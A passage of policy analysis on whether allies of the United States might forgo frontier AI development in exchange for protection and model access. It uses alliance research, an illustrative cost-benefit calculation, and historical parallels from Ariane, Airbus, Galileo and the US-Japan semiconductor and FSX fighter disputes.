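In the 1860s, Austria and France both had reason to fear Prussia, and several theories of alliances predict that they would have joined forces. Instead, they armed separately. According to Morrow, each government found it politically easier to fund soldiers than to give up its quarrels with the other. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

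Austria and France were both major powers. In 1991, Morrow proposed a different exchange for alliances between a strong state and a weak one. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* tests this model against Japan's experience. In the model, the weak state gets security and the strong one gets autonomy, meaning "the freedom to pursue desired changes in the status quo". In practice, this includes bases from which the strong state can send forces elsewhere, and some control over the weak state's policies. Postwar Japan fits the model well, since it gave the United States bases, kept its own forces small and concentrated on economic growth.

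Japan's experience also suggests that an ally may not get its concessions back. Japan's military spending has mostly risen since the 1960s, and its forces have taken on more of the alliance's work, including logistical support in the Indian Ocean in the 2000s. Yet the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Miyaoka suggests that one reason is Washington's fear that it could never recover a base it gave up. Washington might have the same fear about releasing an ally from a promise not to train frontier models. But unlike a base, which also helps to protect Japan, such a promise does nothing for the ally's safety.

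### Whether protected countries spend less on defence

If allies can replace arms, protected countries should spend less on defence. Researchers long disagreed about whether they do. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2018), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, think earlier studies got mixed results because they treated all allies as equally reliable. They argue that democracies are more reliable, partly because a defence pact that a legislature has approved becomes law, which makes it hard for a later government to abandon.

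Using data for 1950 to 2001, they found that a defence pact with a democracy was associated with about 5% lower military spending, after allowing for the country's wealth, wars, rivals and form of government. A pact with a non-democracy was associated with slightly higher spending. Each year's defence budget starts from the last one, so a small yearly effect builds up. In their simulation, a country with a democratic ally spends 39% less after twenty years than a country with no ally. The 39% figure depends heavily on how much of each budget carries over to the next, but the pattern also appears in simpler comparisons. Of the countries that formed a pact with a democracy, 53% reduced the share of their economy spent on defence over the next five years, compared with 34% of countries that formed no alliance.

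A treaty with the United States may not be enough by itself. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, studied American allies between 1960 and 2010 and found that a treaty made almost no difference to an ally's military spending unless the United States kept showing its support. They combined six kinds of signal into one measure: troops, nuclear deployments, joint exercises, arms transfers, leaders' visits and public statements. When the signals were at the 90th percentile of strength, an alliance was associated with defence spending about 0.9% of GDP lower. When they tested each signal separately, the link to lower spending held for visits and statements, even though these cost little, but not for nuclear deployments.

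This result comes from comparing allies with non-allies that received equally strong signals. Judging by the coefficients, among allies alone, those with stronger signals spent slightly more, presumably because Washington focuses most on allies in danger. So the study is poor evidence that one more presidential visit would let an ally cut its budget.

The effect of American support is easier to see when it weakens. In June 2018 President Trump announced an end to joint exercises with South Korea. Soon afterwards South Korea said it would build an aircraft carrier and raise military spending by 10%, citing an uncertain security environment. Allies seem to replace some of their own arms with American protection, as long as they trust it. This research doesn't cover whether they would also give up an industry in exchange for protection.

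### Adding income to the choice

Money saved on arms is a clear gain, because a country with no enemies wouldn't want arms. DiGiuseppe and Poast cite the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin, who called defence spending one of the "regrettables". Frontier AI is different, since a country with no enemies would still want the income from it.

Japan's postwar bargain with the United States made it safer and freed money for its economy. But a bargain to forgo frontier AI would ask allies to give up some of the growth that American protection has helped make possible.

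It is hard to estimate how much allies would give up by forgoing frontier AI, because the industry is so new. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out share-based pay and several other items, was only $1.62 billion. But Tully also reports that the company's stock-market value is expected to be $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. At 25 times earnings, a fairly ordinary ratio for a large company, a $2 trillion value would require profits of $80 billion a year.

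In an economy of $4 trillion, about the size of Japan's, defence savings of 0.9% of GDP would come to roughly $36 billion a year. That is more than ten times Anthropic's adjusted operating income at its early-2026 rate, but less than half the profit that would justify the expected share price. At present profits, an ally might therefore do well to accept protection and let someone else own the laboratory, but the savings wouldn't cover the loss if profits rose to the level investors seem to expect.

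Protection is worth more than the defence budget it saves. If it prevents an invasion of South Korea, it is worth more than any plausible income from AI. But this gives South Korea a reason to accept the bargain only if it would lose the protection by refusing.

### A guarantee the ally already has

Suppose an ally would get a value A from importing AI, B from building its own, and S from American protection. If the United States will defend the ally either way, the ally is choosing between A + S and B + S. Because S is part of both options, a guarantee the ally already has adds nothing as a reward for importing, however large S is.

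Washington can still influence an ally by threatening to withdraw military protection. Suppose the ally values a frontier AI project at B and protection at S, and thinks there is a probability r that Washington would withdraw protection in response to the project. Building is then worth only B + (1 − r)S, so the threat increases the relative value of accepting the bargain by r × S. For a very exposed ally, S is so large that even a small r could be enough to make it accept.

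But r may be close to zero. The United States kept protecting France after France built nuclear weapons, and a language model is a weaker reason to abandon an ally. The United States would also lose the benefits of the alliance, which in Japan's case include bases that would be very hard to replace. Threatening to withdraw protection would probably reduce S too. An ally that learns its defence depends on its technology policy will wonder what else its defence depends on, and may start spending more on its own forces.

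A new guarantee would be a real reward, but Washington may not want to offer one to the countries that lack it. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper argue in *To Arm or to Ally?* that great powers want to keep their clients safe without being dragged into unwanted wars, so they offer alliances only to states whose interests closely match their own. The United Arab Emirates has no explicit nuclear guarantee and could gain a lot from one, but Washington would have to accept the risk of fighting for it. Washington could offer existing allies something less than a new guarantee, such as more troops or joint exercises. The reward would then be only the improvement, and an ally would have to believe that it would last.

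### An illustrative calculation

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are purely illustrative, in billions of dollars a year.

Suppose that using frontier AI is worth 400 to an ally's economy, and that owning the developer would add 80. A fallback model, such as an open-weight one, is worth 200. Building a frontier developer costs 100 whether or not it works, and it works with probability 0.8. If it fails, the ally uses the fallback. Building is then worth

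0.8 × (400 + 80) + 0.2 × 200 − 100 = 324.

If the ally accepts American access instead, it gets 400 while access holds and 200 if Washington or the developer cuts it off, perhaps because computing power has run short. With p as the probability that access holds, accepting is worth

400p + 200(1 − p) = 200 + 200p.

This is more than 324 when p is above 0.62. If a cut-off would leave the ally with nothing, accepting is worth only 400p, and p has to be above 0.81. (This assumes that a country which had tried to build would still have the chips and staff to run a fallback. If it too were left with nothing, building would be worth 284 and the threshold would be 0.71.)

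An 80% chance of success is generous, though. Leicht's joint project would cost $125 billion a year, and he doubts that it will happen at all. The result changes quickly as the chance falls:

| Chance that building succeeds | Value of building | Access must hold with probability above | The same, if a cut-off leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 324 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
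| 0.3 | 184 | No minimum | 0.46 |

With a 30% chance of success, building is worth less than the fallback model. The ally should then accept American access even if it is certain to lose that access, because it saves the 100 by not building. If the loss is certain, building becomes the better choice only above a success rate of about 36%. A single middle power is probably below that rate, and a large, well-funded coalition might be above it. So an ally can distrust Washington completely and still be right not to build, provided that the fallback is decent.

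In the first row, a new guarantee worth 36, the defence saving worked out above, lowers the required probability from 0.62 to 0.44. An existing guarantee that Washington will keep in any case leaves it at 0.62. If Washington threatens to withdraw the guarantee, the ally sees a one-in-five chance that it will follow through, and losing protection would cost 150 a year, then the expected value of building falls by 30 and the required probability falls to 0.47. Protection can therefore change a close decision, but an ally that expects to lose access and could probably build would still build.

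An ally is also more likely to build if it expects the United States to keep selling to it afterwards rather than cut it off in retaliation. The calculation assumes that an ally that tries to build and fails can't go back to American models. If it could buy them on the same terms as everyone else, building would be worth 324 + 40p, and the ally should accept the bargain only if the probability that access holds is above about 0.78.

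The calculation also treats access as either holding or failing. If p is the share of time that access works, then 0.62 is a very low threshold, and a cut-off of a few weeks, like the one in June 2026, barely lowers p. But cut-offs won't come at random. One during a war or a trade dispute could do far more damage than one of the same length at another time, and a cautious government would require a higher p than a calculation based on averages gives.

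### Civil nuclear power without the bomb

Allies that forwent nuclear weapons didn't have to choose between safety and income on this scale, because a supplier can provide nuclear power without the bomb. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, whereas weapons typically use about 90%. A patron can sell an ally the reactor and its fuel, and inspectors can count the fuel. The ally gets all the electricity and can even become a competing supplier, as South Korea did when it built nuclear power stations in the United Arab Emirates.

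Civilian and military nuclear technology aren't completely separate. Enrichment and reprocessing plants, such as the one South Korea wanted to buy from France, can make material for both reactors and bombs. But a country can run nuclear power stations without having those plants itself.

General-purpose AI has no separate facility, like a nuclear reprocessing plant, that an ally could give up while keeping the civilian benefits. The same training that lets a model repair a bank's software also lets it look for weaknesses in an enemy's. An ally that promised to forgo only military AI would still want to train the general model, and an inspector watching the computers couldn't tell how the ally would use it. A pledge could exempt specialised systems, such as weather forecasting models, but the exemption would lose value if general models got better at the same work.

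A patron can let an ally use a model without giving it a copy, which the ally could use for other purposes. If the ally's firms and ministries use the model over the internet, the developer can refuse requests for help with weapons and still answer everything else. The ally then gets most of the economic benefit of using AI.

But the arrangement is less generous than selling an ally a reactor. The patron's companies decide which requests are too dangerous, and they may refuse the ally's own defence ministry. The ally also can't stockpile the model's answers, whereas a typical power reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel and its owner can store more. And the ally couldn't go on to sell frontier models, as South Korea did with reactors, because it would have promised not to develop them.

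### Users may gain more than owners

The strongest counterargument is that an ally may lose very little by not producing frontier AI, because the users of a new technology usually gain far more than its producers. The best-known estimate is Nordhaus's, summarised in *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) from the NBER, an American economics research organisation. He studied American non-farm business between 1948 and 2001 and found that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation as extra profit. Their share was about 7% in the first year, but imitation and better products reduced it by roughly 20% a year, so that it was below 1% after ten years. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

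If AI followed this pattern, owning a developer might add 10 rather than 80 in the calculation above. Building would then be worth 268, and the ally should accept access if the probability that access holds is above 0.34.

Forethought relies on the same pattern when it argues that allies could prosper on imported AI, because most of the world's factories and skilled workers are outside the United States. It advises allies to invest in things that become more valuable when AI is plentiful, such as robots, batteries and solar panels.

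Some direct evidence indicates that users gain a lot from AI chatbots. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. Users wanted $124.50 on average. That comes to $172 billion a year across the country, while four leading companies took in about $14 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports a later survey that raised the American figure to $183 billion in July 2026. All of the increase came from new users, as the average value per user had fallen slightly.

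People may choose differently with real money than they do in a hypothetical question. A minority of enthusiasts also account for much of the total, while half of the users in March would have given up the chatbots for about $11. More importantly, the comparison leaves out what businesses pay. Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 was larger than that worldwide consumer figure for all four companies in 2025, and Fortune (2026) put its annual rate in May at over $47 billion, with OpenAI's above $40 billion. Businesses presumably gain more from AI than they pay for it, but the survey didn't measure how much more.

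Nordhaus's 2.2% also understates what a country would lose, because it covers only profits above the normal return on investment. A country with a frontier laboratory would also have the ordinary profits, the engineers' salaries and the taxes on both. The figure is an average across very different industries. NBER's summary contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and the innovator keeps almost nothing, with drugs, where patents let companies keep a large share.

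Frontier AI has features of both. Competitors copy each other's models quickly, which should push prices down, but very few companies can train the best ones, and computing power is scarce. So far Anthropic's position has strengthened. It took in about 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 two quarters later. This is the opposite of the erosion Nordhaus found, but two quarters are weak evidence. More efficient use of its chips may also explain part of the increase.

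In the late 1990s, investors added about $6 trillion to the value of internet and computer companies, but by Nordhaus's estimates those companies could expect to capture only about $400 billion of it. A $2 trillion AI developer could be overvalued in the same way, and whoever owns it would bear the loss. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it can't cancel. If AI becomes cheap, countries that only buy it will benefit from the lower prices without paying for those contracts.

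Forethought hopes the gains will arise outside the United States, which depends on allies' factories and skilled workers remaining scarce. That seems reasonable while AI needs human experts to guide it, but less so as AI learns what the experts know and robots make it easier to build new factories in America. Forethought itself thinks that, without countermeasures, the United States could end up producing about 99% of the world's output.

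The gains from using AI may also be uneven. In an IMF working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used records of how people in different countries use Anthropic's models and found that, in developing economies, a small group of professional jobs accounted for virtually all of the labour cost saved. A large middle power such as India might therefore gain much less from access than one would expect from its population, at least until more of its workers use AI.

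The reply weakens the case for owning a laboratory, but if users receive most of the value, an ally that loses access loses most of it. Suppose use is worth 800 instead of 400, with the fallback still at 200 and ownership at 10. Accepting would then be worthwhile only if the probability of access holding were above about 0.65, up from 0.34. The more valuable AI is to its users, the more an ally needs either a reliable supplier or its own model.

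The ally's budget is also a problem. A government can tax a laboratory's profits, its engineers' pay, and local firms that become more profitable by using AI, but it can't tax the $124.50 a month in benefit that a household gets from a free chatbot. If much of the gain from AI reaches allies in that form while the taxable profits go to America, their citizens could be better off even as their governments struggle to pay for defence. The allies would then depend even more on American protection.

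## Airbus, Ariane and Galileo: when allies refused to depend on American technology

Western Europe had American military protection throughout the Cold War, and it could buy American airliners and satellite services. Its governments still spent large sums developing their own airliner and rocket, and later their own navigation satellites. All three technologies had civilian markets, so in that respect these decisions resemble the choice about frontier AI more than the decisions about nuclear weapons do.

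### Ariane, and a bargain over rockets that failed

Intelsat, the consortium on which Forethought models its AGI project, was founded in 1964 to run a single worldwide network of communications satellites. The American member began with 61% of the votes, compared with 30% for all of Europe, and could block any decision. By the early 1970s the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but American firms received 92% of its spending.

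In 1965 President Johnson made it American policy not to help other countries build rival satellites. Rostow's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) softened the wording, but officials could still refuse rockets, parts and know-how for any satellite that conflicted with the single network. The United States also offered privileged access as a substitute for an ally's own technology. The memorandum directed officials to encourage "selected allied nations" to use American military communications satellites, normally at their own expense, instead of developing independent ones.

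France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they wanted to catch up with American aerospace technology, earn money, win Intelsat contracts and gain prestige. The hope of contracts partly came true. Suppliers outside the United States got none of the work on Intelsat's first generation of satellites and at least 28% of the work on the fourth. But Symphonie's budget rose from $40 million to almost $130 million in three years, and the requirement to split the work equally between French and German firms caused delays.

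The two governments asked NASA to launch the satellites. In October 1968 NASA agreed to do it for a fee, provided both sides could agree that Symphonie was experimental. Venditti (2019), in *Europeanization of Space*, explains that this ruled out regular commercial traffic. The French and Germans took the answer as a refusal and planned to use Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing together. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and its last version exploded in November 1971. The two governments had to go back to NASA, which launched the satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use.

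Meanwhile, Washington had invited Europe to help build the Space Shuttle. The U.S. State Department preferred that Europe pay for its part by dropping its own launcher. The 1971 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* reported that, in return for giving up their launcher, the Europeans insisted on a promise that the United States would launch their regional communications satellites. This is the closest match in the three cases to an AI bargain, since the allies would have forgone a technology in exchange for guaranteed access to it.

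The American offer to launch European satellites kept changing. In October 1970 American officials indicated that they would launch a European satellite unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members voted against it. Four months later, after American industry had lobbied for stricter terms, they wanted two-thirds to vote in favour. In 1972 they also withdrew much of the Shuttle work they had discussed. Stoessel's *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, from October 1972, reports German advice that firmer launch assurances might convince other Europeans that they didn't need a rocket. Stoessel thought France wanted independence for its own sake and perhaps some help with its military missiles. President Nixon issued a public assurance that month, but it still tied communications satellites to Intelsat's rules.

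On 31 July 1973 ministers from ten countries met in Brussels, and by dawn they had agreed to build the rocket that became Ariane. By Venditti's figures, France agreed to pay 59.5% of the cost, West Germany 19.6% and Britain 2.4%. The deal also included a Shuttle laboratory that West Germany wanted and a maritime satellite for Britain. In 1970 Europe's chief negotiator had estimated that developing a launcher and making the Shuttle contribution Washington was asking for would each cost about $1 billion over ten years.

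Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979. European governments alone couldn't keep it busy, so its managers had to sell launches around the world. Via Satellite (2026) recalls that an early order came from Intelsat. They were also lucky. ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* notes that the Shuttle was supposed to fly every week at an unbeatably low price. Instead it ran late, while the United States temporarily stopped making two of its older rockets. By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the commercial launch market.

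ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* says the American "non-compete clause" on Symphonie gave Europe the resolve to build its own launcher. ArianeGroup builds the rocket and has an interest in that account, but André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, also thought that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the Americans had sold the two Symphonie launches without conditions. France had wanted a launcher for years and probably would have kept wanting one anyway, so the conditions mattered more for the partners whose money it needed. A 1974 memorandum prepared for Nixon suggested that a more generous launch policy might still lead to Ariane's cancellation, but the partners had already signed up to the programme by then.

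### Airbus

American companies built most of the West's passenger jets in the 1960s, and Washington had not refused to sell them to Europe. European manufacturers were too small to compete separately. In September 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop a large short-range airliner together, with the stated aim of strengthening European aviation technology and promoting economic progress. Britain left in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. France and West Germany went ahead and set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970.

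The British doubts looked reasonable for some time. The first Airbus, the A300, entered service in 1974 but sold very little until an American airline, Eastern, ordered 23 in 1978. Britain rejoined the following year. Airbus reported its first operating profit around 1990, about twenty years after it was founded.

Governments funded Airbus in the meantime through launch aid. A government lent a large part of the cost of developing a new model, and the manufacturer repaid the loan through a levy on each aircraft sold. If the model failed, the government bore much of the loss. In a 1990 study for the US Commerce Department, Gellman Research Associates estimated that governments had committed $13.5 billion to Airbus.

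Airbus also relied on American suppliers. The A300 used General Electric engines, so a large American company gained from every sale. In 1972 Washington blocked General Electric from sharing advanced engine technology with a French partner, but Nixon allowed it a year later, with conditions. The partnership's engine later powered many of Airbus's best-selling A320s. This somewhat supports Leicht's hope that Nvidia would lobby for the right to sell chips to an allied AI project, although jet engines didn't raise the same security fears.

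The United States fought Airbus mainly through trade rules. A 1992 agreement limited direct government support to a third of a new aircraft's development cost. In 2004, after Airbus had overtaken Boeing in deliveries, the United States abandoned the agreement and took its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU filed its own complaint about Boeing. The WTO found that both sides had given improper subsidies, and it allowed American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. Rappler (2021) reports that businesses paid over $3.3 billion in duties.

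In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years. President Biden's *Statement on the Tariff Suspension Agreement With the European Union*, published by The American Presidency Project, also promised that they would work together against unfair Chinese practices in the industry. A former American trade official told HeraldNet that the two sides had left open whether Airbus had to repay the aid. The truce was still fragile in late 2026. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the two sides extended it in July, but that in October the American trade representative warned that a $3.4 billion loan to Airbus from the EU's lending arm might violate it. The dispute could also damage their wider trade deal. Allies can therefore subsidise a commercial rival for half a century, and annoy Washington by doing so, without ending the alliance.

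### Galileo

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European officials feared that the United States might degrade the signal again, or switch it off, in a crisis in which Europe had no say. The United States was willing to discuss cooperation over GPS, but not to share control of it. In 1999 the European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, arguing that Europe needed control over a service its transport would depend on. The Commission also wanted European companies to have a larger share of a growing market.

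In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object to Galileo. American forces wanted to be able to jam other navigation signals over a battlefield while still using their own. Galileo's planned signals overlapped with the frequencies of a new American military signal, so jamming Galileo could have disrupted the American signal too. In March 2002 the State Department said that GPS would meet everyone's needs and that it saw "no compelling need for Galileo".

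Some European governments, including Germany's and Britain's, had been hesitating over the cost. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe would become a vassal if it gave up the project, and later that March EU ministers released €450 million for development. The American objections didn't stop Galileo, and they may have helped its supporters by making dependence look less comfortable.

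Washington then changed its aim from preventing Galileo to making it safe for American forces. Under an agreement signed in Ireland in June 2004, the Europeans moved their restricted signal away from the American military one, and the two sides chose a common design for their civilian signals. Each side could then jam the other's civilian signal locally without losing its own military service, and an ordinary receiver could use both systems. A similar agreement on AI would let an ally build frontier models if it accepted specific safety limits, though a model's capabilities are far harder to check than a signal's frequency.

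Galileo was supposed to start work in 2008 and cost a little over €3 billion, much of it paid by private investors. Talks with the investors collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers took over the funding. The first services began in December 2016, and the EU had spent roughly €10 billion by 2020.

Even then, Europe was less independent than it had hoped. In 2024 it launched four Galileo satellites on American SpaceX rockets, because it had retired Ariane 5, lost access to Russian rockets, and was behind schedule with Ariane 6. De Selding writes in *EU governments' refusal to book rockets in advance* that governments spent years trying to keep Ariane 6's losses acceptable and now risk having to launch their own satellites on foreign rockets, because production may not keep up with demand.

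### Allies that were content with GPS

Other allies decided to use GPS. President Reagan had promised civilian aircraft free use of it in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Japan built its car-navigation industry on GPS and launched its own navigation satellite in 2010 to improve GPS coverage among tall buildings and mountains. It has since decided to expand to seven satellites, enough to work without GPS if necessary. Britain lost access to Galileo's secure signal when it left the EU. It considered building its own system for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020 and kept using GPS.

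Relying on GPS is unusually easy to accept. It is free, and nobody asked Japan to promise not to build an alternative. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so the United States doesn't know who is using them and can't cut off just one country's banks or delivery firms. It could jam the signal across a region or degrade it everywhere, but American phones and airlines use it too. An AI developer, by contrast, knows who its customers are, charges them, and can refuse everyone from a particular country.

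### Dependence, income or prestige

Income was the main motive for Airbus. Its founders wanted European factories to keep making airliners, and they faced no threat of being cut off from American technology. Fear of dependence was a much stronger motive for Galileo, although the Commission also counted on new business.

The two motives are hard to separate for Ariane. The United States was willing to launch Symphonie, but not to let it compete with Intelsat, so Europe would have lost a commercial opportunity by depending on American rockets. AI developers set a similar condition when they restrict the use of their models to build rival ones. An ally might accept that condition if it only wanted to use AI in its hospitals and factories. The condition would be much harder to accept if developers defined rival products so broadly that the ally's own software companies couldn't compete.

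Prestige mattered most in France, and it helps explain why France offered to pay more than half of Ariane's cost. It is much less helpful in explaining why Switzerland and Denmark also signed. Smaller partners usually wanted contracts, and the agreement divided Ariane's work among the countries in proportion to what each paid.

American protection seems to have had some influence on which countries led these projects. France, which had its own nuclear weapons and had left NATO's military command, was the keenest on independence in space. West Germany, which relied on American troops, was readier to work with NASA. But West Germany still helped to pay for all three projects, and Britain was often the most reluctant of the three countries despite having its own nuclear weapons. Washington doesn't appear to have threatened to withdraw protection over any of the projects, so we can't tell from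 them whether such a threat would have worked. Washington put more pressure on Japan over fighter aircraft and semiconductors.

### Why frontier AI would be harder to copy

Tan and colleagues take Airbus as the model for their public AI company, but the Europeans had far more time than an AI project would have. A rocket can also remain useful when its technology is outdated. Stoessel described Europa III, a planned successor to Europa, as inferior to American rockets of the mid-1960s, and Ariane's designers chose simple, familiar technology. Customers still bought Ariane launches, because an old-fashioned rocket that flies on time puts a satellite into orbit as well as a modern one does. An outdated AI model, however, gives much less protection against an attacker with a newer one.

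Frontier AI would also be far more expensive. Leicht's figure of $500 billion for four years is nearly fifty times what the EU had spent on Galileo by 2020. European governments could treat Galileo as one programme among many and keep paying when it ran eight years late, but an AI project with the same delay would miss several generations of models and chips.

These three projects are also famous because they survived. Europe's attempt to build its own computer industry is a less encouraging precedent, and probably a closer one for frontier AI, since computers changed faster than rockets or airliners. In the mid-1960s Washington held up the sale of a powerful American computer to France's nuclear weapons programme. France responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a national computer company. In 1973 that company joined Germany's Siemens and the Dutch firm Philips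 in Unidata to compete with IBM. The venture ended in 1975, when the French government pulled out and chose to merge its company with the French subsidiary of Honeywell, an American computer maker.

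## The FSX fighter and semiconductor disputes between the United States and Japan

Japan succeeded in computing where Europe's Unidata had failed. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and Japanese engineers wanted to build a fighter as good as the best American models. Japan had left nuclear weapons to the United States and still relied on it for defence, but Americans increasingly saw Japan as a rival. A speaker at a 1991 Senate Finance Committee hearing described the United States as "running neck-and-neck in the economic race with Japan and with Germany", two countries it had promised to defend.

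### Memory chips

At the end of the 1970s, American firms had over 60% of the world chip market and Japanese firms less than 30%. By mid-1985 each had about 45%, according to Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. The change was greatest in DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, where the American share fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986 while Japan's rose to 75%. Demand also slumped, and a DRAM that cost $3.00 in early 1984 sold for $0.75 in mid-1985. Of the American firms that sold DRAMs to other companies, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the market.

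Japanese firms lost money in the slump too, and Irwin cites an official estimate that lost market share explained only a quarter of the fall in American chip companies' revenues. But the American companies accused Japan of keeping foreign chips out of its market and of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. In 1985 they filed complaints under American trade law, and the Commerce Department opened a dumping case of its own.

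For several years the alliance had shielded Japan from this kind of pressure. In the early 1980s, the State Department and the National Security Council wouldn't let American negotiators even hint at retaliation, for fear of damaging the wider relationship. In January 1985 the secretaries of state and defence helped defeat a proposal for import targets by reminding President Reagan of America's larger interests in Japan. The Pentagon stayed neutral in the chip dispute. Some of its officials wanted cheap Japanese components and good relations with an important ally.

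Japan gave way because it sold so much to the United States. In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced preliminary dumping margins of roughly 20% to 188% on Japanese memory chips, and without a settlement Japanese exporters would have faced duties of that size. In May the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if the talks failed. An American negotiator then told the Japanese, apparently as a bluff, that the cabinet was ready to retaliate.

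The two governments reached an agreement on 30 July and signed it on 2 September (GATT, *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products*, 1986). Japan agreed to prevent dumping in the United States, monitor the prices of its exports to other countries, and encourage Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. In his *Memorandum on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement* (1986), Reagan suspended the American unfair-trade case only for as long as Japan kept its commitments.

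The most contentious commitment was in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), since published by The World and Japan Database. In it, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. Japan said this "can be realized", but that it depended on competition and on the efforts of buyers, sellers and both governments. The US government treated the figure as a promise, which the Japanese government denied having made.

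On 17 April 1987, less than eight months after Japan and the United States signed the five-year semiconductor agreement, Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. American officials attributed $135 million to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in Japan's market, where the foreign share had risen only from 8.5% to 9.0%. The tariffs covered a tiny part of Japan's exports to the United States, but they showed that Washington would punish an ally over trade. The United States lifted the tariffs tied to dumping by November 1987 and the rest when the two countries renewed the agreement in 1991. The foreign share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992, then slipped to about 18% the following year.

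### Who gained from the chip agreement

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) enforced the agreement by pressing firms to produce and export less, which raised prices. The price of one common DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, although surging demand for computers also contributed. Irwin cites an estimate that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in 1988 from a single type of DRAM. American computer makers, who were paying the higher prices, organised against the agreement, and the 1991 version dropped the price floors.

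The American companies that had left the DRAM market didn't come back. Several of them planned a joint manufacturer, U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 for lack of money and committed customers. High prices made it easier for South Korean companies such as Samsung to enter the market, and their competition later helped drive Japanese companies out of it. Japan's last large producer, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it a year later. American firms recovered mostly in other products, such as Intel's microprocessors.

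The 1986 agreement made Japanese firms richer in its first years, and South Korea would probably have become a serious competitor even without the agreement. This weakens the claim in some accounts that the agreement caused Japan's decline in chips. Still, the agreement shows a danger in restraining one ally at a time. If Washington persuaded Japan to forgo frontier AI but left South Korea free to build it, Japan would lose a possible industry and the United States might still face a new rival.

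### Japan's plan for its own fighter

In 1985 Japan was planning a new fighter, the FSX, and its defence engineers wanted to design it domestically. They estimated that each aircraft would cost ¥5.3 billion to ¥5.8 billion, about half what Japan was paying for American F-15s built under licence. American experts later argued that development would cost two or three times the Japanese estimate.

Lorell (1995) interviewed scores of American officials for *Troubled Partnership*, the main history of the dispute, written for the research organisation RAND. He finds that the American manufacturers wanted a sale, while the Pentagon opposed the Japanese design mostly for military reasons. A Japanese fighter would take money from the rest of Japan's small defence budget and might not work well alongside American forces. A stronger arms industry could also help Japan follow a more independent security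 policy.

Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, at first ruled out heavy pressure and any explicit link to trade, because Japanese resentment could damage the alliance. James Auer, his department's Japan specialist, told a Japanese official that "we are going to pressure you by not pressuring you". This approach had some effect on Japanese politicians but not on the engineers, who by the end of 1986 seemed more determined than ever to build their own aircraft.

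In January 1987, Pentagon officials stopped trying to keep trade and security separate and began warning the Japanese about the mood in Congress. Senator John Danforth of Missouri, where both competing American manufacturers had their headquarters, said Japan had no excuse for building the aircraft alone when it had a $60 billion trade surplus with the United States. The chip tariffs followed in April. In May, Americans learned that the Toshiba Machine Company had secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make its submarines quieter. In June, Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official, warned that refusing to follow American leadership on the FSX would fundamentally reorder the alliance.

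Japan offered to develop a new fighter with the United States, but the Pentagon refused. In October 1987 Japan agreed to modify the American F-16 instead. Its defence minister, Yuko Kurihara, said he had given up the domestic design to maintain good relations based on the security treaty.

The two governments signed the detailed agreement in November 1988. Japan would pay for development, estimated at $1.2 billion, and American companies would do 40% of the work, according to *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's auditor was then called. The United States would receive some of the project's technology free and could buy other technology that Japan had developed itself. Japan would receive F-16 design data and could use its own radar, electronic warfare system and mission computer, and a Japanese company would lead the project.

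### Washington reopens the deal

Japanese officials thought the agreement was settled, but in early 1989 Congress attacked it as a gift of aerospace technology to a commercial rival. GAO (1989) told Congress that the Pentagon and State Department had negotiated it without consulting the Commerce Department. The new president, George H. W. Bush, ordered a review. Some of his advisers wanted to cancel the project and have Japan buy finished F-16s, while others wanted to leave the agreement unchanged.

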